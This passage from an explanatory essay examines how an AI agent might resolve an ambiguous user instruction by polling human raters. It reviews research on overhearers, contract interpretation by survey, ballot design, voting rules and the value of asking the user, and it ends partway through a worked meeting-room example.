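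The data can't provide a failure rate either. Askers replied to only 7% of comments. A language model classified 11.9% of those replies as showing a satisfied asker and 9.4% as showing a dissatisfied one, while the rest gave no clear verdict. Clear feedback therefore exists for about 1.5% of comments, and askers who got what they wanted may often have left without replying. Srikanth and colleagues wanted to study what goes wrong, so they chose 400 exchanges with a dissatisfied asker and 100 with a satisfied one for annotation. Only 20% of the annotated set was therefore positive, compared with about 56% of all replies with a clear verdict.

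Some askers had no definite reading in mind. One had asked whether literature can be "not about humans". When an answerer tried to clarify the question, the asker thought it might be about whether biology textbooks count as literature, but wasn't sure. Another asked about the resting position of the tongue and was pleased with an answer that related it to a speaker's native language, which they had never considered. In such cases there is no intended reading for raters to recover. This is probably less of a problem with instructions to an agent, because people who ask for an action can often picture the result. But a user who types "clean this up" in a hurry may just want less mess, and then it matters more which results she would accept than which one she had in mind.

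The Reddit threads make it plausible that people converge on one reading of many unclear questions, but they don't show how often the asker meant that reading. A direct test of the method would have users write down what they mean before anyone votes, then count how often the winning reading matches what they wrote.

### When words and examples fit two readings

In an older experiment, the researchers chose the intended meaning themselves, so the correct answer was known. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, asked people to label sentences X or Y according to a single feature, such as whether the sentence mentions an indoor location. Each sentence had two features that could determine the label. If "The researcher is in the museum" gets an X and "The bear is in the meadow" gets a Y, the rule could be about human subjects or indoor locations.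 "The researcher is in the meadow" would get an X under the first rule and a Y under the second.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They saw one example of each label and then labelled a new sentence. When the instruction named the relevant feature, they were perfect on five of the six tasks. When the researchers blanked out the feature, accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, on nearly all tasks. A larger crowd would not have helped, because nothing the participants saw showed which feature mattered.

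The exception was negation. Participants got every answer right when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained "not", although nothing in the instruction pointed to it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. The crowd method is at its best here, because a shared habit fills a gap in the instruction. But the same habit produces confident mistakes when the intended rule is whether the sentence contains a proper noun, which the same sentences also allow. Someone who saw only that the participants agreed could not tell which rule was intended.

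The study also compared people with language models from 2022. As participants saw more examples, up to twenty, with the correct label after each, the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, learned the intended rule significantly better than people did. Those models are out of date, but the human result still suggests that raters shown a list of a user's past choices may not find the pattern in it.

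### Raters as overhearers

The setting can determine what an instruction means. Srikanth and colleagues give the example of "How do you do happy hour?", which could be about drinks, prices or hosting a party at home. On a forum about alcoholism, the writer probably wants to know how somebody in recovery can get through happy hour without drinking, while on a forum for international students the question is more likely to be about etiquette. A one-line description of the forum, which takes almost no effort to add, would be enough to move raters from one reading to the other.

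Other parts of the setting are harder to pass on, because they consist of what the user and the agent already know about each other. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, argue that speakers tailor what they say to the particular people they are talking to, which they call audience design. A speaker may refer to a man as Aloysius if she thinks her listener knows him by that name. Listeners rely on this tailoring, and can often settle on one interpretation only by assuming that the speaker expected them to reach it. A user who writes "clean this up" to an agent that exported the charts an hour earlier may expect it to know what she wants cleaned up. Nine strangers reading the same instruction can't safely assume that it gives them enough information, because she chose her words for the agent.

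In conversation, people also check that they have understood each other. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She has not understood, so she repeats his last words as a question, and waits for him to confirm before answering that they don't. For Clark and Brennan, Alan has not managed to ask his question until both of them believe that she has understood it well enough for their purposes. They call the process of reaching this belief grounding. If a user gives an instruction and then boards a plane, the assistant can't go through this process with them.

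*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes the roles that the psychologist Herbert Clark distinguished in a conversation. Besides the speaker and the addressee, there may be side participants, who belong to the conversation but aren't being spoken to at that moment, and overhearers, who have no right to join in. An overhearer who listens secretly or later is an eavesdropper. In the crowd method, the agent is the addressee. A rater is an overhearer because she can't ask the user anything, and strictly speaking an eavesdropper because she reads the instruction afterwards.

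#### How much overhearers miss

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark measured how much less people understand when they can only overhear a conversation in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). One participant, the director, told another, the matcher, how to arrange twelve abstract figures in a certain order. They repeated the task with the same figures over several rounds. Overhearers heard every word and tried to arrange the figures too, but couldn't speak to the director.

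Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. The matchers were nearly perfect. Overhearers who listened from the beginning placed about 80% of the figures correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round placed only 68 to 73% correctly, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

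This happens because the director and the matcher work together. A matcher who is unsure which figure the director means can ask, and the two keep talking until both think the matcher has identified it. They then move on, whether or not an overhearer has understood. An overhearer sometimes recognises the figure early and has to wait, sometimes recognises it late and falls behind, and sometimes picks the wrong one.

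Late arrivals face a further difficulty because the pair have already developed a shorthand. Wang and colleagues used recordings of ten pairs who matched pictures of dogs and baskets, and the pairs used about half as many words in the second round as in the first. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first round before settling on its rectangular shape, and by the fourth round a brief label was enough. A rater who sees a single instruction from a user who has worked with the same agent for months is most like a late arrival. If "clean this up" has become shorthand between the user and the agent, the rater cannot tell that from the words.

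Outsiders can often work out what players in a game mean by their private names for images. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, people from Prolific read chat transcripts from such a game and chose which of twelve images the players were describing. In the first comparison, 60 people read transcripts from 40 games, usually without the rest of the game for context. They chose the right image 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. The players' names evidently kept some connection to how the images looked.

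Accuracy depended more on the image than on who was judging. Outsiders also did much better with descriptions that resembled those from other groups. So a crowd works best when the speaker uses words much as everybody else does, as the argument for the method assumes. A rater who sees one short instruction has little chance of noticing that the user is using words unusually.

In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues measured how much seeing a game's history helps, separately from taking part in the game. They picked ten games in which the players had developed a strong shorthand, and showed each of 196 outsiders all the transcripts from one game. About half read them in the original order and the rest in a random order. Reading in the original order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.24, and having played in the game multiplied them by a further 4.35.

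If somebody reading in random order would get a description right half the time, somebody reading in order would get it right 69% of the time (odds of 2.24 to 1), and somebody who had also been a player would get it right 91% of the time (about 9.7 to 1), leaving aside smaller effects. The second gain is uncertain because, as Boyce's team acknowledges, the players may simply have tried harder than the outsiders. If the estimate is roughly right, an agent can reduce the raters' disadvantage by showing them the user's earlier instructions in order, together with what happened after each. But that history may be private, and the agent can't give raters the larger part of the advantage, which comes from taking part.

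Taking part matters less when the user is away, because then the agent, like the raters, can't ask her anything. But the agent has a record of its work with her, and a vote by people without that record shouldn't overrule clear evidence in it. However, a model may not use that record well. Wang's team tested the leading models of early 2025 as overhearers. The models placed at most 76.5% of the pictures correctly and did not improve consistently as they read more of the same pair's conversations.

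### Where things belong in a house

Tidying is a hard case for the method because people have many habits in common and differ in many others. Almost everybody keeps milk in the fridge, but mugs may go in a cupboard, on a shelf or on hooks above the sink.

*Housekeep* (2022) treats tidying as a matter of common sense. It presents a dataset for virtual robots that must tidy a house without detailed instructions. For each of 268 objects in each of 17 rooms, ten people marked where the object belongs in a tidy house and where it might turn up in an untidy one. The placements that the majority agreed on are treated as correct.

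It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Before calculating kappa, the researchers kept only the eight annotations out of ten that agreed best with each other. Suppose seven people mark a shelf as the right place for a mug and three mark it as wrong. Of the 45 possible pairs of people, 24 (53%) agree. Dropping two of the three dissenters leaves 28 pairs, of which 21 (75%) agree.

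Dropping outliers makes sense if the aim is to find a reasonable default, since some of them will be careless clicks. It doesn't help in estimating how well a majority predicts what one person wants, because the two people who disagreed may have been inattentive or may keep their mugs somewhere else. The agreement *Housekeep* reports is therefore evidence that common readings exist for household objects, but it overstates how many people share them.

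*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that preferences about where to put things can vary greatly with personal taste or cultural background. Its robot therefore learns from the person it works for, and needs only a handful of examples of where that person puts particular objects. A language model condenses the examples into general preferences, which the robot applies to objects it has not seen before. For example, if somebody puts two woollen jumpers in a drawer and two jackets on hooks, the model might infer that knitwear goes in the drawer and outerwear on the hooks.

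In real-world tests, the robot put away 85.0% of objects successfully. That figure covers the whole system, including recognising and picking up objects, so it doesn't measure how well the robot inferred preferences, nor does it compare the robot with a crowd. But it suggests that a few examples from the right person can be enough to act on. An agent in a shared folder may already have such examples. If its log records that the user deleted the previous week's charts on each of the last three Fridays, that is better evidence for reading B (deletion) than the votes of people who don't know about those deletions.

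If the agent included the Fridays in its description, the raters would probably choose B as well, but mostly because of the log, and the agent could have drawn the same conclusion without paying anybody. A crowd adds more when the user is new and has no log, or when her past behaviour doesn't bear on the choice. Almost any adult can say what to do with the milk, so a robot doesn't need to wait for personal examples before taking it off the counter.

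### Interpreting contracts by survey

Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), two legal scholars, go further than anyone in robotics in defending the judgement of a crowd. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, they propose to move much of contract interpretation from judges and lawyers to the public. When the parties disagree about what a clause means, a large group of representative respondents would answer a survey about it, and the meaning that a majority supports would win. They call this the survey interpretation method. It is very close to the vote in the crowd method, with a court in place of the agent.

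*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* supports its proposal with a precedent, pointing out that courts already use surveys successfully in trademark and unfair competition law. Surveys make sense for trademarks because a typical question is whether shoppers would confuse one brand with another, and shoppers are the authority on their own confusion, which a judge can only guess at.

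Experts don't always agree about contracts either. *How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) mentions a dispute between the Los Angeles transit authority and a contractor, in which a California appeal panel disagreed with the lower court's interpretation and reversed a $93 million judgment. The article relies on how people who would sign such contracts understand them, and some of its co-authors have a business interest in surveys. But the case illustrates that one careful reader can be confident about a text that another careful reader understands differently, a risk an agent also takes when it relies on its own first interpretation.

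Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz also use their method in experiments to examine how changes in a contract's wording could have made an intended meaning clear. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for the makers of an AI agent. A company could show "clean this up", "tidy this folder" and "sort these files" to different groups of people, see which wording leaves the least doubt, and have its product suggest that wording to users, so that fewer instructions need a vote.

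#### Who should answer the survey

Who counts as a representative respondent may depend on the contract. A consumer's phone contract and an agreement between two shipping companies have different readers, and words can have a special meaning in a trade. *Should Contract Provisions Mean What Most People Think They Mean?*, a post on the contract-writing blog Adams Drafting, quotes a study of choice-of-law clauses, which state which jurisdiction's law governs a contract. The study drew on 86 interviews and e-mail exchanges with lawyers, who explained how they wanted courts to interpret their clauses. Most people have probably never thought about such a clause, so a large sample of the public could agree on a reading that nobody in the business uses.

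The same applies to the folder. If the team works in a laboratory where "cleaning" data means removing faulty measurements, nine colleagues would be better raters than ninety strangers, because they use the word as the user does and already know much of the setting. The premise that raters understand words as most people do is useful only if the user also understands them that way. When the user is a specialist, the agent needs raters from the same field, who are harder to find and may have an interest in the outcome.

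#### Why courts can settle for the ordinary meaning

Courts interpreting contracts want to do justice in the individual case, but they also want general rules. *Contract Meta-Interpretation* (Bayern, 2016) places this conflict at the centre of the debate. Using a survey is closer to applying a general rule, because it gives the same answer to everyone who signed the same words, including people who honestly understood them differently.

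Holding people to the ordinary meaning of their words can be fair in a contract. Once the parties are in dispute, each has a reason to claim whichever meaning suits it, and neither can prove what it privately had in mind. Both could have known the ordinary meaning in advance, and neither can change it afterwards, so contract law often relies on it. A party with an unusual understanding loses, but it had the chance to ask for clearer words before it signed.

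Most of the benefits claimed for the survey method are also benefits to the system as a whole. According to a favourable review in the legal journal Jotwell, the method should lower litigation costs, make contracts shorter and more readable, and give firms less opportunity to bully opponents in court with expensive lawyers. Surveys could bring all of these benefits even if they regularly got one party's actual intention wrong.

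An AI assistant serves one user. When she tells it to "clean this up", no opponent has relied on the ordinary meaning of her words, and she has no reason to lie afterwards about what she wanted. If most users mean sorting and she doesn't, a court's reasons for holding her to the majority's reading don't apply, because she hasn't promised anybody anything. That reading is useful only as evidence of what she meant, and any better evidence, such as her own reply the next morning, should replace it.

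The shared folder weakens the contrast because the user's colleagues have interests too. Suppose she tells the team that the agent will clean up the folder overnight. Her colleagues will probably take "clean up" in its ordinary sense and leave their files where they are. If she meant deletion, the raters who chose sorting were wrong about her but right about what her colleagues expected, and the agent would have good reason to check with her before deleting any of their files.

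## Turning raters' votes into a consensus

Whether the raters are colleagues or strangers, the agent has to ask them something, and the wording can decide which reading wins. About "clean this up", it could ask any of these:

- What do these words mean?
- What did this person mean?
- What would you want if you had written this?
- Which mistake would be worst?

A single rater could honestly give a different answer to each of these questions. Suppose that, according to the description, the user exported a new set of charts this morning and an older set is still in the folder. A rater might think the words usually mean sorting the files (A), but that this user probably wanted the old charts gone (B). He himself might want the open document fixed (C), because he finds files by searching and never looks at folders. And he might consider a wrong deletion the worst mistake. If nine raters each understood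 the question in their own way, their combined votes wouldn't measure any one thing.

The agent should ask raters what the user meant, because that is what it needs to know. Asking only what the words mean encourages raters to ignore the setting. Asking what they would want themselves is easier for them, because they don't have to guess about anyone else, and it suits a company choosing a default for users much like the raters. Asking which mistake would be worst reveals little about meaning, but the answers can help the agent decide how careful to be. That question should probably come last, since raters who have just thought about lost files may be less willing to believe that the user wanted a deletion.

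*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) separates descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators themselves believe, from prescriptive annotation, which has them apply a single belief set out in written guidelines. A social media company that wants consistent decisions under its content policy needs the prescriptive kind. The crowd method fits neither kind exactly. The correct answer is what the user meant, but nobody can write that into the guidelines because the vote is meant to discover it. Raters have to use their own judgement about what somebody else wanted, and the ballot should make this clear, for example by including the question of which result the user most probably wanted in the situation described.

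### Designing the ballot

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a rater study that comes close to such a ballot, reported in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair combines "John and Anna are married" with the claim that they are not a couple. The two contradict each other if John and Anna are married to each other, but not if "married" only means that each has a spouse.

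Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, went through each ambiguous pair in three steps:

1. They chose a single label for the pair as it stood.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence by itself with three rewordings in random order, and marked whether each was a possible interpretation. Usually two of these expressed real readings and one was a decoy, which the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back.
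3. They labelled the pair again with each rewording in place of the ambiguous sentence.

At first, the workers agreed barely more than chance would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. Rewording the sentences to remove the ambiguity raised kappa to 0.67. The workers had split five to four on the John and Anna example, but all nine saw a contradiction when the sentence specified that the two were married to each other. Workers marked the real readings as possible 96.7% of the time, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every real reading of a sentence. Much of the disagreement therefore came from ambiguity in the sentences, and workers could recognise readings other than the one they first adopted.

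This supports the method, since it suggests that ordinary raters can judge a list of precise readings. But the agent also has to ask which reading is most likely. If it asked only which readings were possible, most raters would probably accept both sorting and deleting, which would confirm the ambiguity without resolving it.

A single choice has the opposite weakness, because it can hide an ambiguity. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" may express a worry or break bad news. Seven of the nine workers gave the label that fits the worry. This would count as a consensus under the seven-out-of-nine threshold from the folder example, although both readings are ordinary. Asking both questions would let the agent distinguish a reading that raters prefer from one that they consider the only possibility.

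Workers accepted the decoy 46.7% of the time. Accepting it isn't always a mistake, because translating text into another language and back sometimes leaves its meaning intact. This makes such decoys a poor test of attention. For the folder instruction, a better decoy might be "email the files to the client", which nobody who had read the instruction would choose. But an obvious decoy catches only people who click at random, and one subtle enough to catch hasty readers would also catch some careful ones.

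Each rater should see the readings in a different random order. Suppose two of the nine raters click the first entry without looking at the rest. If sorting is always listed first, it needs only five of the other seven votes to reach the threshold. Shuffling spreads careless votes across the readings, though it doesn't remove them.

A vote for "none of these" should stay in the total. If six raters choose A and three think the right reading is missing, A has six votes out of nine and falls short of a consensus. An agent that discarded the three would report a unanimous six out of six. The ballot should also offer a separate "can't tell" option, because lacking information is different from thinking the list is incomplete. Raters may not use it much, though. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of annotation errors, annotators answered "I don't know" in only 158 of 7,732 judgements.

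### What a majority adds

Suppose there are two readings and an odd number n of raters, each of whom picks the right one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that more than half of them are right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. With five raters this rises to 0.837, and with nine to 0.901.

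The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

A stricter threshold reduces errors but often leaves the agent without an answer. If seven of the nine raters must agree, they settle on the right reading about 46% of the time, settle on the wrong one only 0.4% of the time, and reach no consensus the remaining 53% or so. A system that only has to choose its next reply in a conversation can use a lower threshold, and Chorus used 40%.

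By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the wrong reading more likely to win when most raters misjudge what the user meant. If only 40% of raters pick the intended reading and the rest pick the other one, a majority of five is right with probability 0.317, and a majority of nine with probability 0.267. The strict threshold doesn't help much. At least seven of the nine would agree on the wrong reading 23% of the time and on the right one 2.5% of the time, so about nine in ten of the agent's consensuses would be wrong.

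Most raters can be wrong about what a requester, the person who posts the task, wants. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reports an experiment in which workers decided whether images showed a dog, and the researchers fixed in advance what the requester wanted. In one version, the requester wanted real animals, including wolves and foxes, but no toys, cartoons or statues. Workers were right about 98.6% of the time on clear images and 41.7% of the time on ambiguous ones, although they had seen some examples with the correct labels. In another version, the requester asked for "fake" dogs, meaning animals that people confuse with dogs, and workers were right 42.2% of the time on ambiguous images. Nine people judged each image, and the majority was still wrong on the ambiguous ones. The researchers chose both aims to clash with most people's intuitions, so the figures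 don't show how often raters would misjudge what real users want.

### When users mean different things

If 60% of users mean A by an instruction and 40% mean B, and nothing in the context shows which one a given user means, the majority interpretation will be wrong for 40% of users even if the poll is perfectly accurate.

Real raters do a little worse than that. If each one picks A with probability 0.7, a single rater matches the user's meaning with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A majority of nine picks A with probability 0.901, which raises the probability of a match to 0.58. Paying eight more raters gains four percentage points, and adding any number beyond that could gain at most two more.

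Condorcet's theorem says that the majority of a large enough crowd will almost never be wrong if each rater is right more than half the time and the raters are independent. Here the average rater is right 54% of the time, but the raters aren't independent in the way the theorem requires. Most of them choose A whatever the user means, so most of them are wrong together when she means B.

Another version of the theorem holds the facts fixed (here, what the user meant) and requires independence only within each case. Raters must then be right more often than wrong in every case, but they are right only 30% of the time when the user means B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Fixing more of the facts makes independence more plausible, but it also isolates cases where the voters are mostly wrong.

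### When raters share a mistake

Raters who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake, because they all read the description that the agent wrote.

Suppose the description misleads raters on one instruction in five. On those instructions each rater is right 30% of the time, and on the others 80% of the time. The average rater is still right 70% of the time, as before, but the majority gains far less from extra votes:

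| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, misleading description in one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.786 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.800 |

Adding raters beyond nine doesn't improve accuracy, because a large crowd misreads an instruction exactly when the description it was given is unsound. The agent would do better to vary what the raters see. It could give one group a description based on the file list and another group one based on recent activity in the folder, then treat disagreement between the groups as a sign that one description is missing something.

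### Weighting raters by reliability

A simple vote count gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true response.

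The method needs many questions that the same people have answered. It can begin by treating the majority's answers as correct and measuring how often each rater matches them. It then recalculates the answers with more weight on the more accurate raters, uses the new answers to re-estimate each rater's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. It also produces a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how likely she is to give each possible answer for each correct answer. For example, one rater might recognise 95% of the instructions that call for sorting but only 60% of those that call for deletion.

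Suppose two raters, each right 60% of the time, vote for A, and a third, who is right 90% of the time, votes for B. A majority vote picks A. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its reading by p/(1 − p), where p is the rater's accuracy. The two votes for A contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the vote for B contributes 9, so the odds favour B by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Six of the weaker raters would have to agree on A to outweigh the better one.

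This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, an assumption of the Dawid-Skene model described in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024). A misleading description breaks this assumption. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the model with majority voting in two constructed cases. When most workers answer at random, the model does much better because it identifies the few experts. When there are two types of question and some workers are expert in only one, the model does worse than majority voting because it gives those workers too much weight on the other type. An agent that sends raters both spreadsheets and photo albums might have the same problem.

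Reliability weighting doesn't help when no reading is correct for everyone, and it may make matters worse. Suppose six raters always take "clean up" to mean sorting, three always take it to mean deletion, and users are split in roughly the same proportions. Because the weighting is based on the assumption that each question has one true answer, the three would probably be rated unreliable. Their votes would then lose nearly all their weight, and a real division among users would look like an almost certain answer. The agent could avoid this by scoring raters on instructions whose meaning the users later confirmed, but this wouldn't work with nine strangers who answer a single question, because they have no record to score.

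### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that doesn't need the raters' track records. It asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly answer yes, because they know it as a large historic city, and they expect nearly everybody to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg answer no and expect to be in the minority. The share of "no" votes is therefore higher than the average prediction, and the rule picks "no".

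The underlying argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% if it were not. Suppose also that people know both figures but not which world they live in, so their average prediction of the "yes" share is between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so "no" must be right, even though most people answer "yes" in both worlds.

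The rule could help with the folder if some raters know a relevant fact. Suppose the storage program has a "Clean up" button that deletes duplicates, and only some raters have used it. Sixty percent of raters vote for sorting and predict that 90% will agree with them. The other 40% vote for deletion but expect 70% to choose sorting. The average prediction for sorting is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, which leaves 18% for deletion. Sorting gets fewer votes than predicted and deletion gets more, so the rule picks deletion, which may well be what a user who sees the button every day meant.

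Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues found 21.3% fewer errors with this rule than with a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by 14% on general knowledge. Only the general-knowledge study used Mechanical Turk workers. On 81% of its questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left the rule little chance to change the result. An agent that recruits raters from Mechanical Turk might get a similarly modest gain.

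The number of raters is also a problem. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the rule guarantees a correct answer as the crowd grows without limit. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet worked out how many votes and predictions even the basic rule needs. Simulations by Prelec and colleagues gave good but imperfect results with small groups, so the rule has some use with nine raters but can't be expected to be reliable.

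One of their studies also shows how shared knowledge can distort a vote. Art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. They all took into account that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that knowledge many times. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a work as expensive once about 25% of the votes favoured it. Similarly, raters who all know that most people mean sorting could outvote the few who notice a clue that this user didn't mean that. But a 25% threshold, while reasonable for pricing art, is too low for deciding whether an agent should delete files.

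The rule also assumes that one possible world is the actual one, as the step-by-step account in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) makes clear. There is a fact about what most of a company's users mean, so the rule might help a company that wants to know it. There is also a fact about what a single user meant, but if no rater has any evidence of it, the raters' predictions contain none either. Suppose 60% of raters prefer sorting because that is how they use the words, but on average they predict that 75% will prefer it, because people overestimate how typical they are. The rule then picks deletion, even though nobody who voted for deletion had any evidence of what the user meant.

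### Careless votes and real ambiguity

All these rules produce a winner even when the vote is close, but an agent about to change somebody's files may do better to treat a close vote as a warning. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, consider raters who have to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a wartime slur and answer yes. Both are right on their own reading. Guerdan and colleagues propose keeping every answer that is correct on some reasonable interpretation, and they suggest looking for low agreement to find questions with more than one correct answer.

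A test can accept any answer in the set, but an agent has to either delete the files or leave them. Low agreement also has causes besides ambiguity. Pradhan and colleagues point out that people make random mistakes, which a majority vote corrects if they are rare and independent, and that some questions are hard. An expert could answer a hard question but wouldn't know what to do with an ambiguous one.

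Careless votes tend to scatter over the whole ballot, including the decoy, while an ambiguous instruction tends to divide raters between two or three sensible readings. If all nine raters clicked at random on a ballot with four entries, the decoy would get no votes only about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹). But if only four did, the decoy would still get no votes about 32% of the time, so a decoy with no votes doesn't prove that every rater was paying attention.

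Asking raters for reasons is slower but more informative. In *VariErr NLI*, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. Later they saw all 1,933 combinations of label and explanation, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. They didn't have to agree on a single label, so the method can separate errors from legitimate differences. In the folder case, raters would probably reject "the user wants the report finished" as a reason for deletion but accept "there are nine exact copies", even if they had chosen sorting themselves. If two readings still have support after this check, the instruction is very likely ambiguous.

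A second round takes time and money. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same budget on more votes improved it further. That comparison depends on each question having a right answer that more votes can help identify.

### Returning the question to the user

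Once the agent has ruled out carelessness and difficulty as far as it can, the remaining disagreement is probably about something the raters can't know. Manam, Thomas and Quinn (2022), in *TaskLint*, observe that even small ambiguities can force workers to choose an interpretation arbitrarily. They also describe WingIt, an earlier system in which a worker who doesn't understand an instruction can send the requester a question and a guess at the answer. The requester can let the work continue based on the guess, which may be wrong, or stay available until the work is done to check each guess. The crowd method offers the same choice, except that the guess comes from several people.

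The Find-Resolve-Label workflow of Pradhan and colleagues instead has the crowd find ambiguities and the requester, who knows the intention, resolve them. Workers first look for examples that the instructions leave unclear and give each a short name. The requester then marks some of these as included or excluded. Other workers do the labelling with the marked examples in front of them.

Workers sometimes found readings that the researchers had missed. One submitted a Chihuahua under the name "toy dog", an established term for small breeds. Another sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. An agent could also catch readings it had missed by letting raters who choose "none of these" write in their own.

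Seeing each other's ideas helped the workers at this stage. Of 15 examples from workers who saw earlier submissions, 93% were valid, compared with 60% of 15 from workers who did not. But seeing each other's votes would make the votes less independent, so it would be safer for one group to extend the list together and a different group to vote on it separately.

The requester's answers made labelling much more accurate. In the version where wolves and foxes counted as dogs, workers who saw randomly chosen examples labelled 66.4% of the images correctly. This rose to 89.5% when they saw the ambiguous examples with the requester's decisions about them, and to 91.0% when they saw only the names of the examples. Wolves and foxes remained difficult even with the names, although accuracy on them rose from 14.8% to 74.1%. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the knowledge needed to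 tell the species apart, but some workers may have recognised a wolf and still refused to call it a dog.

In that study the researchers themselves played the requester, so the answers came quickly and never changed. A real user may be slower or less sure of what she wants, but the vote can make the question easier for her. The agent can report that five people took "clean this up" to mean sorting the files and four took it to mean deleting the duplicates, and let her choose with one click. Her answer may also settle later cases. Workers who learned from the requester that a robot dog didn't count later rejected stuffed toys too, although nobody had shown them one. If the user replies that she wants the duplicates deleted but every exported chart kept, the agent has a rule for next Friday that more votes could not have provided.

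## Choosing between acting, asking the user and asking the crowd

The user's answer is the best evidence of what she meant, but it may come too late or take more of her time than a mistake would. Raters can answer while she is away, but they have to be paid. To choose between guessing, asking her and asking them, the agent has to compare the time and money that asking would take with the harm the answer would prevent.

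### The expected-loss rule

The agent needs a probability for each reading, and an estimate of how much harm each action would do if that reading was the intended one. The expected loss of an action is then

EL(action) = Σ P(reading) × loss(action, reading), summed over the readings.

Without further information, the agent should take the action with the lowest expected loss. To decide whether to consult somebody first, it goes through the answers they might give, finds the best action after each one, and averages the expected losses of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The difference between the two figures is the value of the information:

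value = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the answer.

Asking the user or the crowd makes sense only if the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks, which include expense, delay and the demand on the attention of whoever answers. An answer that wouldn't change the agent's choice has no value.

Free information can't raise the expected loss, because the agent can always ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result. The result assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. An agent that trusts a misleading vote too much can end up worse off than if it had guessed.

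### What a perfect poll is worth

Suppose that on a Monday a user tells her agent to book a meeting room for "next Friday". She may mean this week's Friday or the following week's. The booking is non-refundable, so choosing the wrong day wastes 200 dollars. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the case where 80% of users mean this week's Friday and 20% mean the following week's, and a 50% probability to the reverse.

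| What the agent does | Chance of the right day | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books now | 50% | $100 | – |
| Takes a perfect poll first | 80% | $40 | $60 |
| Gets the user's answer first | 100% | $0 | $100 |

The poll is worth 0.3 times the loss from a wrong action, while the user's answer is worth 0.5 times that loss. The poll is worth less because it reveals only the more common reading, and one user in five has the less common day in mind.

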